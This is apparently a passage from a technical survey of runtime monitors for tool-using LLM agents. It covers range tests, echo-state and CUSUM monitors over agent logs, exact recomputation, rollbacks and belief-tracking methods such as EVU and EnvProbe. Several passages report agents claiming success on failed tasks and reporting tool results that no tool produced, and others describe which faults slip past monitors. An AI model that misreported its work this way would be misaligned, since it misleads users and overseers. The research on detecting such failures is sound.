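A *range test* flags values that can't be right, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, derive such rules automatically from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive, a status is always one of a few words, and an end date never comes before a start date. On difficult ToolMaze tasks, their program flagged 79.6% of quiet faults and 1.39% of correct results. If 1 result in 100 were corrupted, about 37% of its alarms would be right, compared with 2% for the agents in Kraishan's experiment.

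ToolMaze's obvious faults inflate this program's detection rate too. When Panthi and Abdelfattah tried faults modelled on real incidents, written by someone who hadn't seen the types of rule the program uses, the rate fell to about 46%. In one breakdown, the program caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. Warnings alone didn't help agents complete more tasks, but their completion rate rose 11 points when the warning listed other tools they could try.

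A *rate-of-change test* compares a value with the previous one. For example, a car's fuel level shouldn't fall by a third while the car is parked. The test is stronger if the program predicts the change. If an account held 1,000 dollars and the agent has just spent 200, the program predicts a balance of 800. A reading of 560 then leaves a residual of −240, although 560 is an ordinary balance. The test needs an earlier correct reading, which Kraishan's agents often lacked because the wrong value typically came at the second step. It is also little use for quantities that can jump, such as share prices.

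A *second source* can be another call to the same tool. In RITE, agents called the faulty tool again in 147 runs with quiet faults. They got the correct value in 87 runs and never got the original wrong one. In the other 60, the new result matched neither. But Zhang and colleagues designed the test so that a repeated call would bypass the fault. The failures that Singh and colleagues found are mostly in the interfaces, so a list cut off at 1,000 records will usually be cut off again. The second source then has to take a route that doesn't share the fault. For example, a second power meter can't reveal a converter fault if both meters report through that converter.

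| Quiet fault | Range test | Rate-of-change test | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative price | Catches it | Usually catches it, if there was an earlier reading | Catches it, if independent |
| Balance 30% too low | Misses it | Catches it, if the program knows the earlier balance and the spending | Catches it, if independent |
| One item missing from a list | Misses it | Catches it, if the program saw the full list and nothing was deleted | Catches it, if independent |
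| List always cut off at 1,000 records | Misses it, unless the program knows the limit | Misses it | Misses it if it uses the same interface |
| Old value from a cache | Misses it | Usually misses it, because nothing seems to have changed | Misses it if it uses the same cache |
| Plausible but wrong category | Misses it | Misses it without an earlier reading | Catches it, if independent |

Stale values, such as a friend's old phone number, are particularly hard to detect because they lie within the normal range and agree with the agent's earlier observations. Zhang and colleagues left them out of RITE because an agent can't recognise one without earlier or dated evidence, which the test didn't provide. A timestamp would help if it came from the original source rather than from the tool's response.

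Both the range test and the model can miss a wrong category. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a profile tool labels a fan of local football as interested in "blockchain" because one video the user watched mentioned it. The label is a valid category and could be true of somebody. Models detected only 10% of the errors when the injected category was too broad or too narrow, compared with 34% when a number was shifted into a neighbouring range.

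## Alarms on agent logs: statistical monitors against exact recomputation

A range test checks one tool result at a time. A program can also monitor a whole run for signs of trouble, much as the CUSUM did with the water tank's innovations. It can use the agent's log, which includes the agent's text, its tool calls, their results and the time each step took. Two researchers built such monitors in 2026, and one of them also tested an alternative that uses no statistics and instead redoes the agent's calculations.

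### Surprise in an embedding

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) applies the Kalman filter's innovation to an agent that searches for evidence. At each step the agent sends a query to a search tool and receives a passage of text. A language model turns the passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The agent's state is a similar list, which starts from the question and changes as passages arrive.

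Unlike a Kalman filter, this monitor has no separate model of what it will measure, so it uses the agent's current state as the prediction. The innovation is

ν(t) = 1 − cos(state, passage)

where the cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The monitor squares the innovation and divides it by S, the average squared innovation in undisturbed runs. Or calls the result the *energy*, and its average over the last three steps is the *drift score*:

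e(t) = ν(t)² / S

D(t) = (e(t) + e(t−1) + e(t−2)) / 3

Suppose innovations in undisturbed runs are usually about 0.2, so S is 0.04. A passage with a cosine of 0.3 then has an innovation of 0.7 and an energy of about 12. If the two previous steps had an energy of 1, the drift score rises from 1 to nearly 5. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the score in undisturbed runs.

The test used 120 episodes of 30 steps each, with questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires facts from more than one passage. From step 5 onwards, the search tool ran a query from a different question, so it returned genuine but irrelevant passages. The monitor raised an alarm in 79.2% of episodes, on average 7.81 steps after the fault began.

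Or's paper reports no false-alarm rate for undisturbed episodes, which makes the 79.2% hard to judge. An agent without recovery mechanisms crossed the threshold in only 7% of episodes, which the paper takes as evidence that instability goes undetected without monitoring. This gap is puzzling because the recovery mechanisms in the published algorithm do nothing until the first alarm, so both agents should have reached that alarm about equally often.

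The simpler agent's state moved towards the irrelevant passages, so its innovations shrank and it looked stable while it drifted from the question. The water tank's observer had the same problem when it followed a faulty gauge. The paper lists a normal gain of 0.35. If that means the state moves 35% of the way towards each new passage, only about 3% of the original state is left after eight steps, roughly the average delay before an alarm.

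After an alarm, the full system could switch to a fallback tool, give new passages less weight or return to an earlier state. It recovered in 3% of the episodes with an alarm, or about three episodes. "Recovered" means only that the drift score fell to 85% of the threshold, which also happens if the agent comes to accept the wrong passages. This may be why the recovery rate rose to 19% when Or stopped giving new passages less weight, which let the agent adapt more freely. Without the fallback tool, no episode recovered.

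Even a perfect version of this monitor would mostly measure changes of subject, not whether a belief is false. A passage that gives the wrong year for a battle is on topic, so it produces a small residual while giving the agent a false belief. A correct passage can produce a large residual, because a HotpotQA question may lead from a film to its director's birthplace. The monitor caught a search tool that answered a different question from the one asked, but it would miss factual errors in an on-topic answer.

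### A predictor fitted on healthy runs

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that learns what to expect next. The study covers 2,823 agent episodes, 770 of them with live agents using real tools. The agents ran on small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most of the failed runs, Dubey injected the fault and so knew the step where it began.

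The monitor reads *telemetry*, numbers that a program can record without access to the model's internals. The basic version uses 43 numbers per step, in three channels. The text channel has 32 numbers calculated from three-character sequences ("invoice" contributes "inv", "nvo", "voi" and so on), so they reflect spelling more than meaning. Another four summarise how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. The remaining seven describe the action, including its type, duration, output length and whether there was an error.

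For each channel, an *echo-state network* predicts the next step's numbers. This is a network with random connections that never change. Its internal values h(t) depend on the current numbers x(t) and on its own previous values, so they retain a fading trace of the run so far:

h(t) = (1 − α) h(t−1) + α tanh(W h(t−1) + V x(t))

x̂(t+1) = A [h(t), x(t), 1]

Here W and V are the random connections, α sets how fast old information fades, and tanh keeps values between −1 and 1. Only A has to be fitted, using least squares with a small penalty on large values, to predict the next step in healthy runs. Fitting took 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a network that learns all its connections.

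The monitor then compares each prediction with what the agent actually did. It divides each error by σ, the typical error for that number in healthy runs, squares the result and keeps the largest:

q(t) = max over all numbers of ((x̂(t) − x(t)) / σ)²

If the network predicts 2.0 for some number, the actual value is 3.5 and the typical error is 0.5, the normalised squared error is 9. Dubey averages q over several random networks. Each channel has its own CUSUM, which adds up q(t) relative to its usual size in healthy runs, and the alarm uses the largest sum. A single average over all 43 numbers would dilute a change that affected only the four uncertainty numbers. Keeping the channels separate mattered more than using an echo-state network, since another type of network did even better with the same arrangement.

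Dubey set the threshold using the highest sum from each episode in a separate set of healthy episodes. For a false-alarm budget of 5%, the threshold is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. The budget is therefore a rate per episode, which is easier to interpret than a rate per step because a long run has more chances to cross a threshold.

### What behaviour reveals

Across nine datasets from real tools, the share of injected failures that the monitor caught varied widely:

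| Injected failure | Share caught, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Looping (the agent repeats itself) | 48–100% |
| A cascade of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Sudden change of goal | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
| Malformed tool output | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The monitor was good at catching failures that change an agent's behaviour. It did worst on the two failures in the table that are most likely to give the agent a false belief, because an agent can summarise the wrong document in the same way it would summarise the right one.

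Dubey therefore added nine measures of the content of tool results, such as how much a result differs from the query and whether structured data is well formed. The best version raised detection of content failures from 27% to 58% and slightly raised detection of behavioural failures. The monitor caught all the corruption on the research tasks, where it showed in the text of the results, but the added measures did not help on frameworks where the corruption left that text unchanged.

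A language model used to judge runs had different weaknesses from the monitor. On one dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified all 21 sudden changes of goal but only 18% of the cases in which something had corrupted the agent's context. The monitor caught all of the corruption cases, so combining the two could be worthwhile, although the judge needs a model call each time and the monitor takes less than a millisecond per step.

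The echo-state monitor's advantage also grows with the number of steps after the fault, because the sums need several steps to grow. Dubey compared it with a memoryless monitor that measures only how far each step lies from a typical healthy step. The echo-state monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when an episode had at most three steps left after the fault began, 14 points higher with four to eight, and 40 points higher with nine or more.

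This limits its use on real logs, many of which end soon after a mistake. In AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another research group, 61% of failures ended within three steps of the mistake. With false alarms limited to 5%, the monitor caught 4.8% of all failures, about as many as random alarms would. It caught 51% of failures with at least nine steps left, but only 53 of the 771 failures had that many. The short abstract of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* leads with a detection rate of 71% at the same false-alarm limit, but that figure comes from simulated telemetry into which Dubey had written the signs of each fault.

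The monitor did worst on failures that nobody had injected. In 30 runs at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, 11 failed on their own. Seven stopped without finishing, three gave an invented count and one gave an answer that its sources didn't support. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts. Its AUROC on the whole set, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, was between 0.31 and 0.42. Chance is 0.5, so the failures tended to look more normal to the monitor than the successes. A five-line program caught all seven unfinished runs by checking whether the last step was empty or only a tool call.

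Eleven failures is a small sample, but a larger study had similar results. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran a CUSUM over the logs of an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success at the end of 64 of those. The monitor combined signs of difficulty, such as long outputs, unexpected screens and phrases like "going in circles". It caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. It caught none of the failures on media-player and document tasks, which tended to end quickly and without these signs.

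Much of what such monitors detect may be the length of a run. In the data from Kumar and colleagues, the number of tokens (the word fragments a model writes) separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.802. The full combination reached 0.828, a difference that could be due to chance. The combination did better during a run, catching 41% of failures with false alarms limited to 10%, against 34% for tokens alone. The link between length and failure also varies by task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that failing runs were longer than successful ones on airline tasks but slightly shorter on retail tasks.

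Statistical monitors can detect the long, repetitive logs that a struggling agent tends to produce. They may miss a false belief, because the agent holding it may have no reason to struggle.

### A new baseline for every deployment

A monitor of this kind needs a baseline of healthy runs, and that baseline differs between agents. Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen2.5 and applied it to Llama 3.1, with the same tasks, tools and types of fault. Its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance, and it raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama's own healthy runs, its AUROC rose to 0.885, so the failures were detectable and the earlier result was poor because the baseline came from Qwen.

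When Kumar and colleagues switched only the planning part of their agent to a stronger model, false alarms tripled at the old threshold, though the scores still ranked failures above successes reasonably well (AUROC 0.717). The model's settings also matter. In high-temperature runs, Dubey's monitor raised alarms on 36% of healthy episodes with a baseline from the same temperature.

A monitor's baseline has to come from successful runs, so a company that updates its model every few months must collect and check a new set of runs after each update. Any failure that the check misses would then count as normal. A few such mistakes may not matter much, since Naagarajan and Streif found that a detector based on a model's internal activations remained useful when about 30% of its calibration runs were failures. But on one newer benchmark, they had too few successful runs to set a baseline.

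### Redoing the sums

Dubey's alternative recomputes the agent's answer from the log, so it doesn't need a model of normal behaviour. Suppose an agent has to look up three invoices and report the total. The tool returns $120, $75 and $45, but the agent reports $230. A program can find the three amounts in the log, add them to get $240 and flag the $10 difference.

Now suppose the agent looks up only the first two invoices and reports 195. The total matches the results it received, so recomputing it doesn't expose the error. A separate check that compares the logged calls with those the task requires catches the missing lookup for the third invoice.

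Dubey ran these checks and the behavioural monitor on the same 120 episodes, of which 63 had succeeded:

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Recomputing the total on its own caught only slightly more failures than the monitor, but it raised no false alarms. If 5% of runs fail, a monitor with these rates would flag 27 failures and about 160 successes in every thousand runs, so only one alarm in seven would be right. Naagarajan and Streif reach a similar conclusion about their own detector and recommend using its scores to decide which runs a person should review first.

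The comparison favoured the checks because the tasks had totals to recompute and because Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures from the same episodes. To address the second advantage, Dubey froze the checks and collected another 120 episodes with new tasks. In these, the checks together caught 93% of the failures, including all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of the eight answers classed as hallucinated. They raised no false alarms in the 64 successful runs, or in the 127 successful runs across both sets. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%, which is far below the monitor's.

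The checks also worked on Llama 3.1 without adjustment. On the second set of tasks, Llama failed 110 times out of 120, and the checks caught every failure and flagged none of the ten successes. The monitor's performance had fallen to chance when it was moved from Qwen to Llama.

Checking that tool calls ran can also expose results that an agent made up. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined the logs of 13 agents on simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tasks. Depending on the model, up to 42.5% of runs reported tool results although no tool had run. The cause was mostly the program around the model. If the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, the program accepted the answer and never made the call.

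Another of Dubey's checks looks at the format of each tool result as it arrives and flags any that doesn't match a form the tool can return. It raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy episodes. It caught 46% of corrupted-context cases and 44% of looping failures, but none of the other injected types. In 215 of the 218 episodes it flagged, the alarm came within one step of the fault, so an agent could stop before acting on the bad result. These results depend on whether the corruption changes the format. A format check would have missed nearly all of Kraishan's altered values, because they kept their type and shape.

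### Why an exact relation needs no threshold

The recomputed total is a residual too. If v₁ to vₙ are the amounts that the tool returned and T is the total that the agent reported, then

r = T − (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

In a run without arithmetic errors, r is zero whether the agent is Qwen or Llama, regardless of how much it writes or how many steps it takes. A change of model therefore doesn't require recalibration.

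Engineers call such an equation an *analytical redundancy relation*. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022) defines it, for an X-ray laser, as a relation that contains only measured quantities and must hold as long as there is no fault. The water tank had one too, but its gauge was noisy, so it needed a threshold. Amounts in an agent's log don't have this noise. If the tool returned 75, the log contains exactly 75, so any difference in the total beyond rounding is an error.

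The behavioural monitor has to separate healthy runs from failed ones, but the two groups overlap. Healthy runs differ in wording, length and order of steps, and some look more unusual than failed runs with no obvious errors. A better predictor could reduce the overlap but not remove it, because a failed run can look ordinary. Checking an exact relation avoids this problem because it tests one condition that must hold, regardless of how the run looks.

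Such relations are hard to find. No equation can determine whether an agent chose a sensible design for a website or correctly understood what its user wanted. Where a relation exists, somebody still has to write it down, and can get it wrong. Gurram found that the stored list of correct tool calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, because the program that generated the tasks had often drawn a product or date at random twice. A check based on those lists would have flagged many correct runs. Gurram instead derived the required calls from the requests, using a separate rule for each of 38 types of task.

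### Rolling back and trying again

An alarm is useful only if acting on it gives a better result than letting the agent continue. Dubey took the 55 failed runs that the checks had flagged in the first set, returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts, and let it continue with different hints. A program with access to the correct answers graded the results.

| What the agent was told after the rollback | Runs recovered |
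|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| Which check had failed | 45% |
| To check its work again | 36% |
| Which check had failed, with the values | 36% |
| To use the calculator | 28% |

A second attempt succeeds by chance 16% of the time, as the first row shows, so about a third of the recoveries in the best condition would probably have happened anyway. After a correction for testing several methods, naming the failed check was the only one that was clearly better than a plain second attempt. It is less certain that it was better than a general reminder, since the gap between 45% and 36% is about five runs. Also giving the agent the values didn't improve recovery further, even though 26 of the 55 detailed hints contained the correct total.

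Across all 120 episodes, the best method raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It did so partly because the checks had flagged no correct runs, so the rollback couldn't spoil any. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for this trade-off. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without help, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

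p × r − (1 − p) × d

so intervening helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In Dubey's trial d was zero, so any rescue was a gain.

False alarms can lower an agent's success rate. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model that predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When they used its predictions to decide when an agent should undo its last action and try again, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 64% to 38%. Interventions helped on simulated household tasks, where the agents failed so often that there were few successes to disrupt.

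The trial by Kumar and colleagues lies between these two. When their alarm went off, a stronger model supplied a correction or a new plan. This rescued 23 of 70 failures. The alarm had also flagged 46 successful runs, and eight of those failed when rerun with the same intervention. The net gain was 15 tasks out of 361.

A rollback can't help if the agent gets the same bad result again. In a separate trial with 25 live episodes, Dubey found that retrying fixed four of five sudden changes of goal but none of the failures caused by a broken tool. In those failures, the alarm was useful mainly for stopping the agent early. For example, a looping agent stopped after 10 steps instead of 30.

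### Wrong inputs that add up

If the tool in the three-invoice example reports the second invoice as 57 dollars instead of 75, the agent adds 120, 57 and 45 and reports 222. The program adds the same three amounts from the log and also gets 222. The agent made every required call, and the format check passes because 57 is a valid number.

In general, let v be the true inputs, v′ the ones the agent received and f the calculation that the task requires. If the agent makes no mistake, it reports f(v′). The program recomputes f(v′), and the residual is

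f(v′) − f(v′) = 0

however far f(v′) is from the correct answer f(v). The power grid had the same problem, since a set of false readings that fitted together left the residual unchanged. Recomputing from the log confirms that the agent's answer follows from what it received. It can't confirm that what it received was true.

The behavioural monitor does no better, because an agent that receives 57 takes the same steps as one that receives 75, with about the same delay and confidence. The text differs by two digits, and amounts also vary between healthy runs. Dubey concludes that a wrong but well-formed number can't be detected from telemetry, only by checking it against an outside reference.

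The same applies when the false belief comes from the agent's own plan. In one document-editing task, Kumar and colleagues found that the agent made wrong assumptions about the style the user wanted, then carried out its plan correctly. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1, whereas the same agent scored 0.99 with the right content. Nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs.

Some wrong inputs leave a trace in the log. Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call just before the tool ran, for example from London to Manchester, so the tool returned correct weather for the wrong city. In 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The altered call was valid, so a format check would have passed it, and recomputing from the results received would have confirmed the wrong temperature. Gurram's program instead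 compared each call with the user's request, which named London. This comparison is also exact, and it doesn't require knowing the weather in either city.

Gurram's program could rerun the tools to get the correct results because the tools were simulated. It reproduced all 10,396 logged results that it tested. A real tool may have no simulator to check against.

A second AI model may not catch an agent's error if it reads the same misleading tool output. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a search tool returned 20 documents from 1920 without disclosing that the list was incomplete. The agent told the user that these were all the documents from that year, and a verifier that saw the same output approved the answer. When the missing disclosures were restored to the tools' output, the verifiers reversed their judgement in most cases.

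## Written beliefs: comparing predictions and paying for checks

A program needs an explicit belief to compute a residual, but a language-model agent usually leaves its beliefs implicit in a long prompt. Several research groups have therefore made agents write down their beliefs so that the agent or another program can compare them with new evidence.

An agent can act on an old or incomplete version of a fact even when the current version is in its context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* calls this *state drift*. Belief drift is broader because it also includes cases in which the agent never received the current version.

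In one test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 306 questions about long conversations, with all the facts it needed in its prompt. It got 36 wrong, and judge models from two families agreed that 16 of those errors were state drift. The true number may be lower, because two human annotators found less drift than the judge models did in a small sample of disputed and undisputed cases.

More reasoning didn't fix these errors. On 50 of the questions, turning on the model's reasoning trace corrected three answers but made seven correct answers wrong, so accuracy fell from 84% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then tried explicit state maintenance, which required the model to write out the history of each fact relevant to the question before answering, including its first value, every revision and its current value. The model then answered under fixed rules, such as replacing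 an earlier value with a later one and recalculating a total if one of its inputs had changed. On the same benchmark, this raised DeepSeek's accuracy by an average of 20.9 percentage points across six memory and retrieval systems.

A simpler control prompt produced about 19 points of that 21-point gain. It gave the model the same text and word limit but only asked it to extract relevant information, with no histories or rules. The histories and rules mattered more for a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-9B, adding 12 to 25 points to the control's result. They also added about 20 points for DeepSeek on StateMemBench, the researchers' own benchmark, but that benchmark's questions target the same errors the rules are meant to prevent.

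The researchers also built a memory system, StateMem, that stores each fact separately, with links to the facts it was derived from. When a fact changes, ordinary code marks everything derived from it as possibly out of date. DeepSeek answered 36.3% of the StateMemBench questions correctly with StateMem, compared with 14.9% when it had the whole conversation in its prompt. Marking old values as replaced accounted for the largest part of the improvement. Removing the links between facts made no clear difference, with accuracy at 37.3%.

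### An observer in words

*Seeing Isn't Believing* examines a similar failure over a single step. An agent looking for a knife in a simulated household goes to a table and receives a list of objects that includes a knife, then writes that it still needs to find one. Among agents fine-tuned on example runs, 77% of failed runs contained this kind of error, compared with 7% of successful runs.

To find out when the belief went wrong, the researchers collected 100 such cases and asked the agents yes-or-no questions at three points. Before the action, the agents leaned towards neither answer. After choosing the action but before seeing its result, they leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. Seeing the result barely changed their answers. The researchers call this *belief inertia*. It resembles a tank observer with a gain close to zero, which keeps predicting but hardly corrects its estimate.

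When the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia, so an overlong prompt wasn't the cause. Adding a correct description of the situation to the prompt raised the success rate, so the agents could act well once they had the facts.

Their remedy is called Estimate-Verify-Update, or EVU. Before choosing its next action, the agent writes three things:

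1. **Estimate:** what it expected its last action to show.
2. **Verify:** whether the actual observation confirms or contradicts that expectation.
3. **Update:** a short description of the situation as it now stands, such as where the agent is, what it is holding and where the objects it needs are.

These steps correspond to the tank observer's predicted reading, residual and correction. The new description then replaces most of the history in the next prompt.

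The researchers tested EVU on three sets of simulated tasks. These are some of the success rates in settings that were not part of the training data:

| Agent | Tasks | Without EVU | With EVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | Household (ALFWorld) | 47.6% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | School science (ScienceWorld) | 57.8% | 60.9% |
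| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on examples | Household | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on examples | School science | 13.7% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | Household | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | School science | 52.8% | 70.8% |

Across all the tests, EVU raised scores by an average of 10.4 points for small models trained to use it and 3.3 points for the larger model that only received new instructions. The household test has 134 tasks, so DeepSeek's gain there is about three tasks. The evidence for EVU is therefore much stronger for small trained models than for large prompted ones.

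Part of EVU's benefit might come from the extra writing. To test this, the researchers told DeepSeek to reflect several times before acting. It wrote slightly more than with EVU but completed 46.3% of the household tasks, compared with 49.8% with EVU, a gap of about five tasks. EVU also scored higher on the science tasks than MEM1, a method that summarises the history without comparing predictions with results (70.8% to 64.9%).

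With EVU, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average time per task fell by about a quarter, even though its output rose from 41 to 153 tokens per turn. The prompt shrank from 1,213 to 893 tokens because the short description had replaced the history.

### When one model predicts and judges

In the tank, the prediction came from an equation and the reading from a gauge. In EVU, one language model writes the prediction, judges the comparison and revises the belief. Its errors in these three roles are not independent, just as the readings of power meters that share a converter are not independent. If the model overlooks the knife in the list, it can write that the observation confirms its expectation of no knife, which leaves the belief wrong but with a written confirmation attached.

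EVU also collects the prediction too late, after the agent has seen the result. The formula for the estimate takes the new observation as an input, and the agent reports both what it expected to see and what it saw in response to a single prompt. A model that has already read the result can adjust its stated expectation to fit. The program around the model could prevent this by requesting the prediction and storing it before running the action.

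EVU may work mainly because it forces the model to write about the latest observation. The researchers' measurements fit this explanation. When they questioned the agent between the three steps, the largest improvement came at the update, when the model wrote out its new belief. But by then the correct answer was usually in the prompt, so the agent may only have been repeating it.

Even a perfect comparison would not protect the agent from a quiet fault, because the agent may adopt the tool's wrong value, as the tank's observer followed the faulty gauge.

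*EvoBelief* predicts an action's outcome before acting and is slower to revise its beliefs. If the prediction is wrong, the system writes a hypothesis, such as "heating this compound above 80 °C destroys it", and specifies in advance which results would support or refute it. The agent can't use the hypothesis in planning until tests in different episodes have supported it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent completed 66.4% of household tasks, compared with 42.5% without the learned rules. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 76.1% and 44.8%. These rules describe how an environment responds to actions, so they would not cover a single changed fact, such as a friend's new phone number.

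*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the two jobs to different models. One is trained to maintain a list of beliefs, and the other to choose actions based on that list, without access to the full history. Each belief carries one of seven labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". In three text-adventure games, this raised the average success rate by 14.5 percentage points with one small base model and 5.3 points with another, compared with the best agent trained to act directly from the history. With only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown", the success rate with the second base model fell from 79.3% to 65.3%, so the degrees of certainty were useful. Both the belief model and the action model start as copies of the same base model, so they could share its blind spots.

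The labels were not accurate as probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Agent-BRACE's score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during an episode, which is still slightly worse than that baseline. The scoring method may partly explain this, because it counts "unknown" as a probability of zero. An agent that honestly labels a true claim "unknown" therefore gets the worst possible score for it.

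Written beliefs also depend on the *harness*, the program around the model that controls what the model sees and which actions it can take. Yi and Song (2027), in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, gave one model the same coding tasks through six harnesses. One blocked risky commands, for example, and another skipped resource-intensive tests. At each step, the model wrote down its view of the task and how it expected the task to develop. In the quarter of comparisons where these forecasts differed least between harnesses, the recommended next actions were of different types 28% of the time, compared with 59.5% in the quarter where the forecasts differed most. Yi and Song compared the beliefs with one another and not with the truth, so the experiment doesn't show which harness gives an agent the most accurate beliefs.

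### Choosing what to check

All of these agents except EvoBelief's rely on what they happen to observe while working, so they can miss a silent change. Checking the environment could reveal the change, but each check takes a step the agent could have used for its task. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) studied how an agent should use a limited number of checks. Their system is called EnvProbe.

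The agent keeps a table of beliefs, each in its own *field*, such as "search tool: loaded" or "key: in the kitchen". A check returns the true value of one field and writes it into the table. In the main experiments, an agent had 30 steps and could use at most seven of them for checks. The environments were simulated, so Song and Cai could compare the whole table with the truth at the end. They measured accuracy as the share of fields that were correct.

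Before each step, EnvProbe gives every field a score:

score = c + s + u + d

Each part lies between 0 and 1:

- **Criticality (c)** is the field's importance to the task, divided by that of the most important field.
- **Staleness (s)** is the number of steps since the last check, as estimated by the agent, divided by 10 and capped at 1.
- **Uncertainty (u)** is 1 minus the agent's stated confidence.
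- **Dependency (d)** is 1 if the field could directly block the next planned action, 0.5 if the action depends on it indirectly, and 0 if it is unrelated.

If any field scores at least 1.5 and the agent has checks left, it checks the field with the highest score. Otherwise it carries on with the task.

Suppose an agent is about to upload a report. The upload needs an open connection, and the connection needs a valid login. The scores might be:

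| Field | c | s | u | d | Full score | c + d only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection is open | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.05 | 1.8 |
| Login is valid | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Log file is called "run7" | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Archive folder is empty | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With the full score, the agent checks the name of the log file, which has nothing to do with the upload. This field scores highest because the agent reports that it is unsure of the name and hasn't checked it for a while. With only c and d, the agent would check the connection. Song and Cai describe failures of this kind, in which an agent checks an uncertain but unimportant field before the one that blocks its next action.

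The example also shows a problem with the threshold. Checking the connection resets its staleness and uncertainty, but c and d still add up to 1.8, which is above the threshold of 1.5. An agent that followed the published algorithm exactly would keep checking fields until it had used all seven checks, and only then upload the report. A practical version needs a rule against immediately rechecking a field.

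### More accurate beliefs, and what helped

Song and Cai compared EnvProbe with an agent that ran checks at regular intervals. Some tasks involved tools that depend on one another. Others were spatial tasks in which objects moved and routes opened or closed without the agent's involvement.

| Tasks | Accuracy with periodic checks | Accuracy with EnvProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Tool dependencies (220 paired runs) | 0.313 | 0.431 |
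| Spatial (440 paired runs) | 0.303 | 0.341 |

Both differences are too large to be due to chance. But even with EnvProbe, more than half of the agent's beliefs were wrong at the end.

To find out which parts of the score helped, Song and Cai removed them in turn on the tool tasks:

| Score | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| All four parts | 0.431 |
| Without criticality | 0.271 |
| Without dependency | 0.310 |
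| Without staleness | 0.405 |
| Without uncertainty | 0.488 |
| Criticality and dependency only | 0.491 |

Criticality and dependency come from the structure of the task, while the agent reports staleness and uncertainty. Dropping both self-reports raised accuracy from 0.431 to 0.491. Nearly all the gain came from dropping uncertainty, since dropping staleness alone slightly lowered accuracy.

It is not clear how the checks produced these gains. On the spatial tasks, 73.5% of EnvProbe's checks corrected a wrong belief, compared with 55% of randomly chosen checks. On the tool tasks, where accuracy rose more, the recorded share was zero. Song and Cai attribute the zero to an error in how they counted useful checks for fields that had no value yet. If so, the zero is meaningless, and there is no direct evidence that the checks on the tool tasks corrected wrong beliefs.

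The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which probably introduced many errors itself when it rewrote the table. The table is correct at the start in the published algorithm, but even with periodic checks, accuracy on the tool tasks fell below 60% after an average of 1.7 steps. If a tenth of the fields changed at each step, those changes alone would leave about 80% correct after two steps. A current model should make fewer mistakes, which could change both the value of checks and the best way to choose them.

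### Confident errors

An agent might be tempted to check only the beliefs it is unsure of. There is a simple limit on how well this can work. Let E be the set of wrong beliefs at some step, and let C be the wrong beliefs that the agent holds with a confidence of at least α. If the agent checks only beliefs with a confidence below α, it never checks anything in C. The most it can find is the rest of E, so

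share of wrong beliefs found ≤ (|E| − |C|) / |E| = 1 − |C| / |E|

If an agent has ten wrong beliefs and is confident about nine of them, it can find at most one, however many checks it has.

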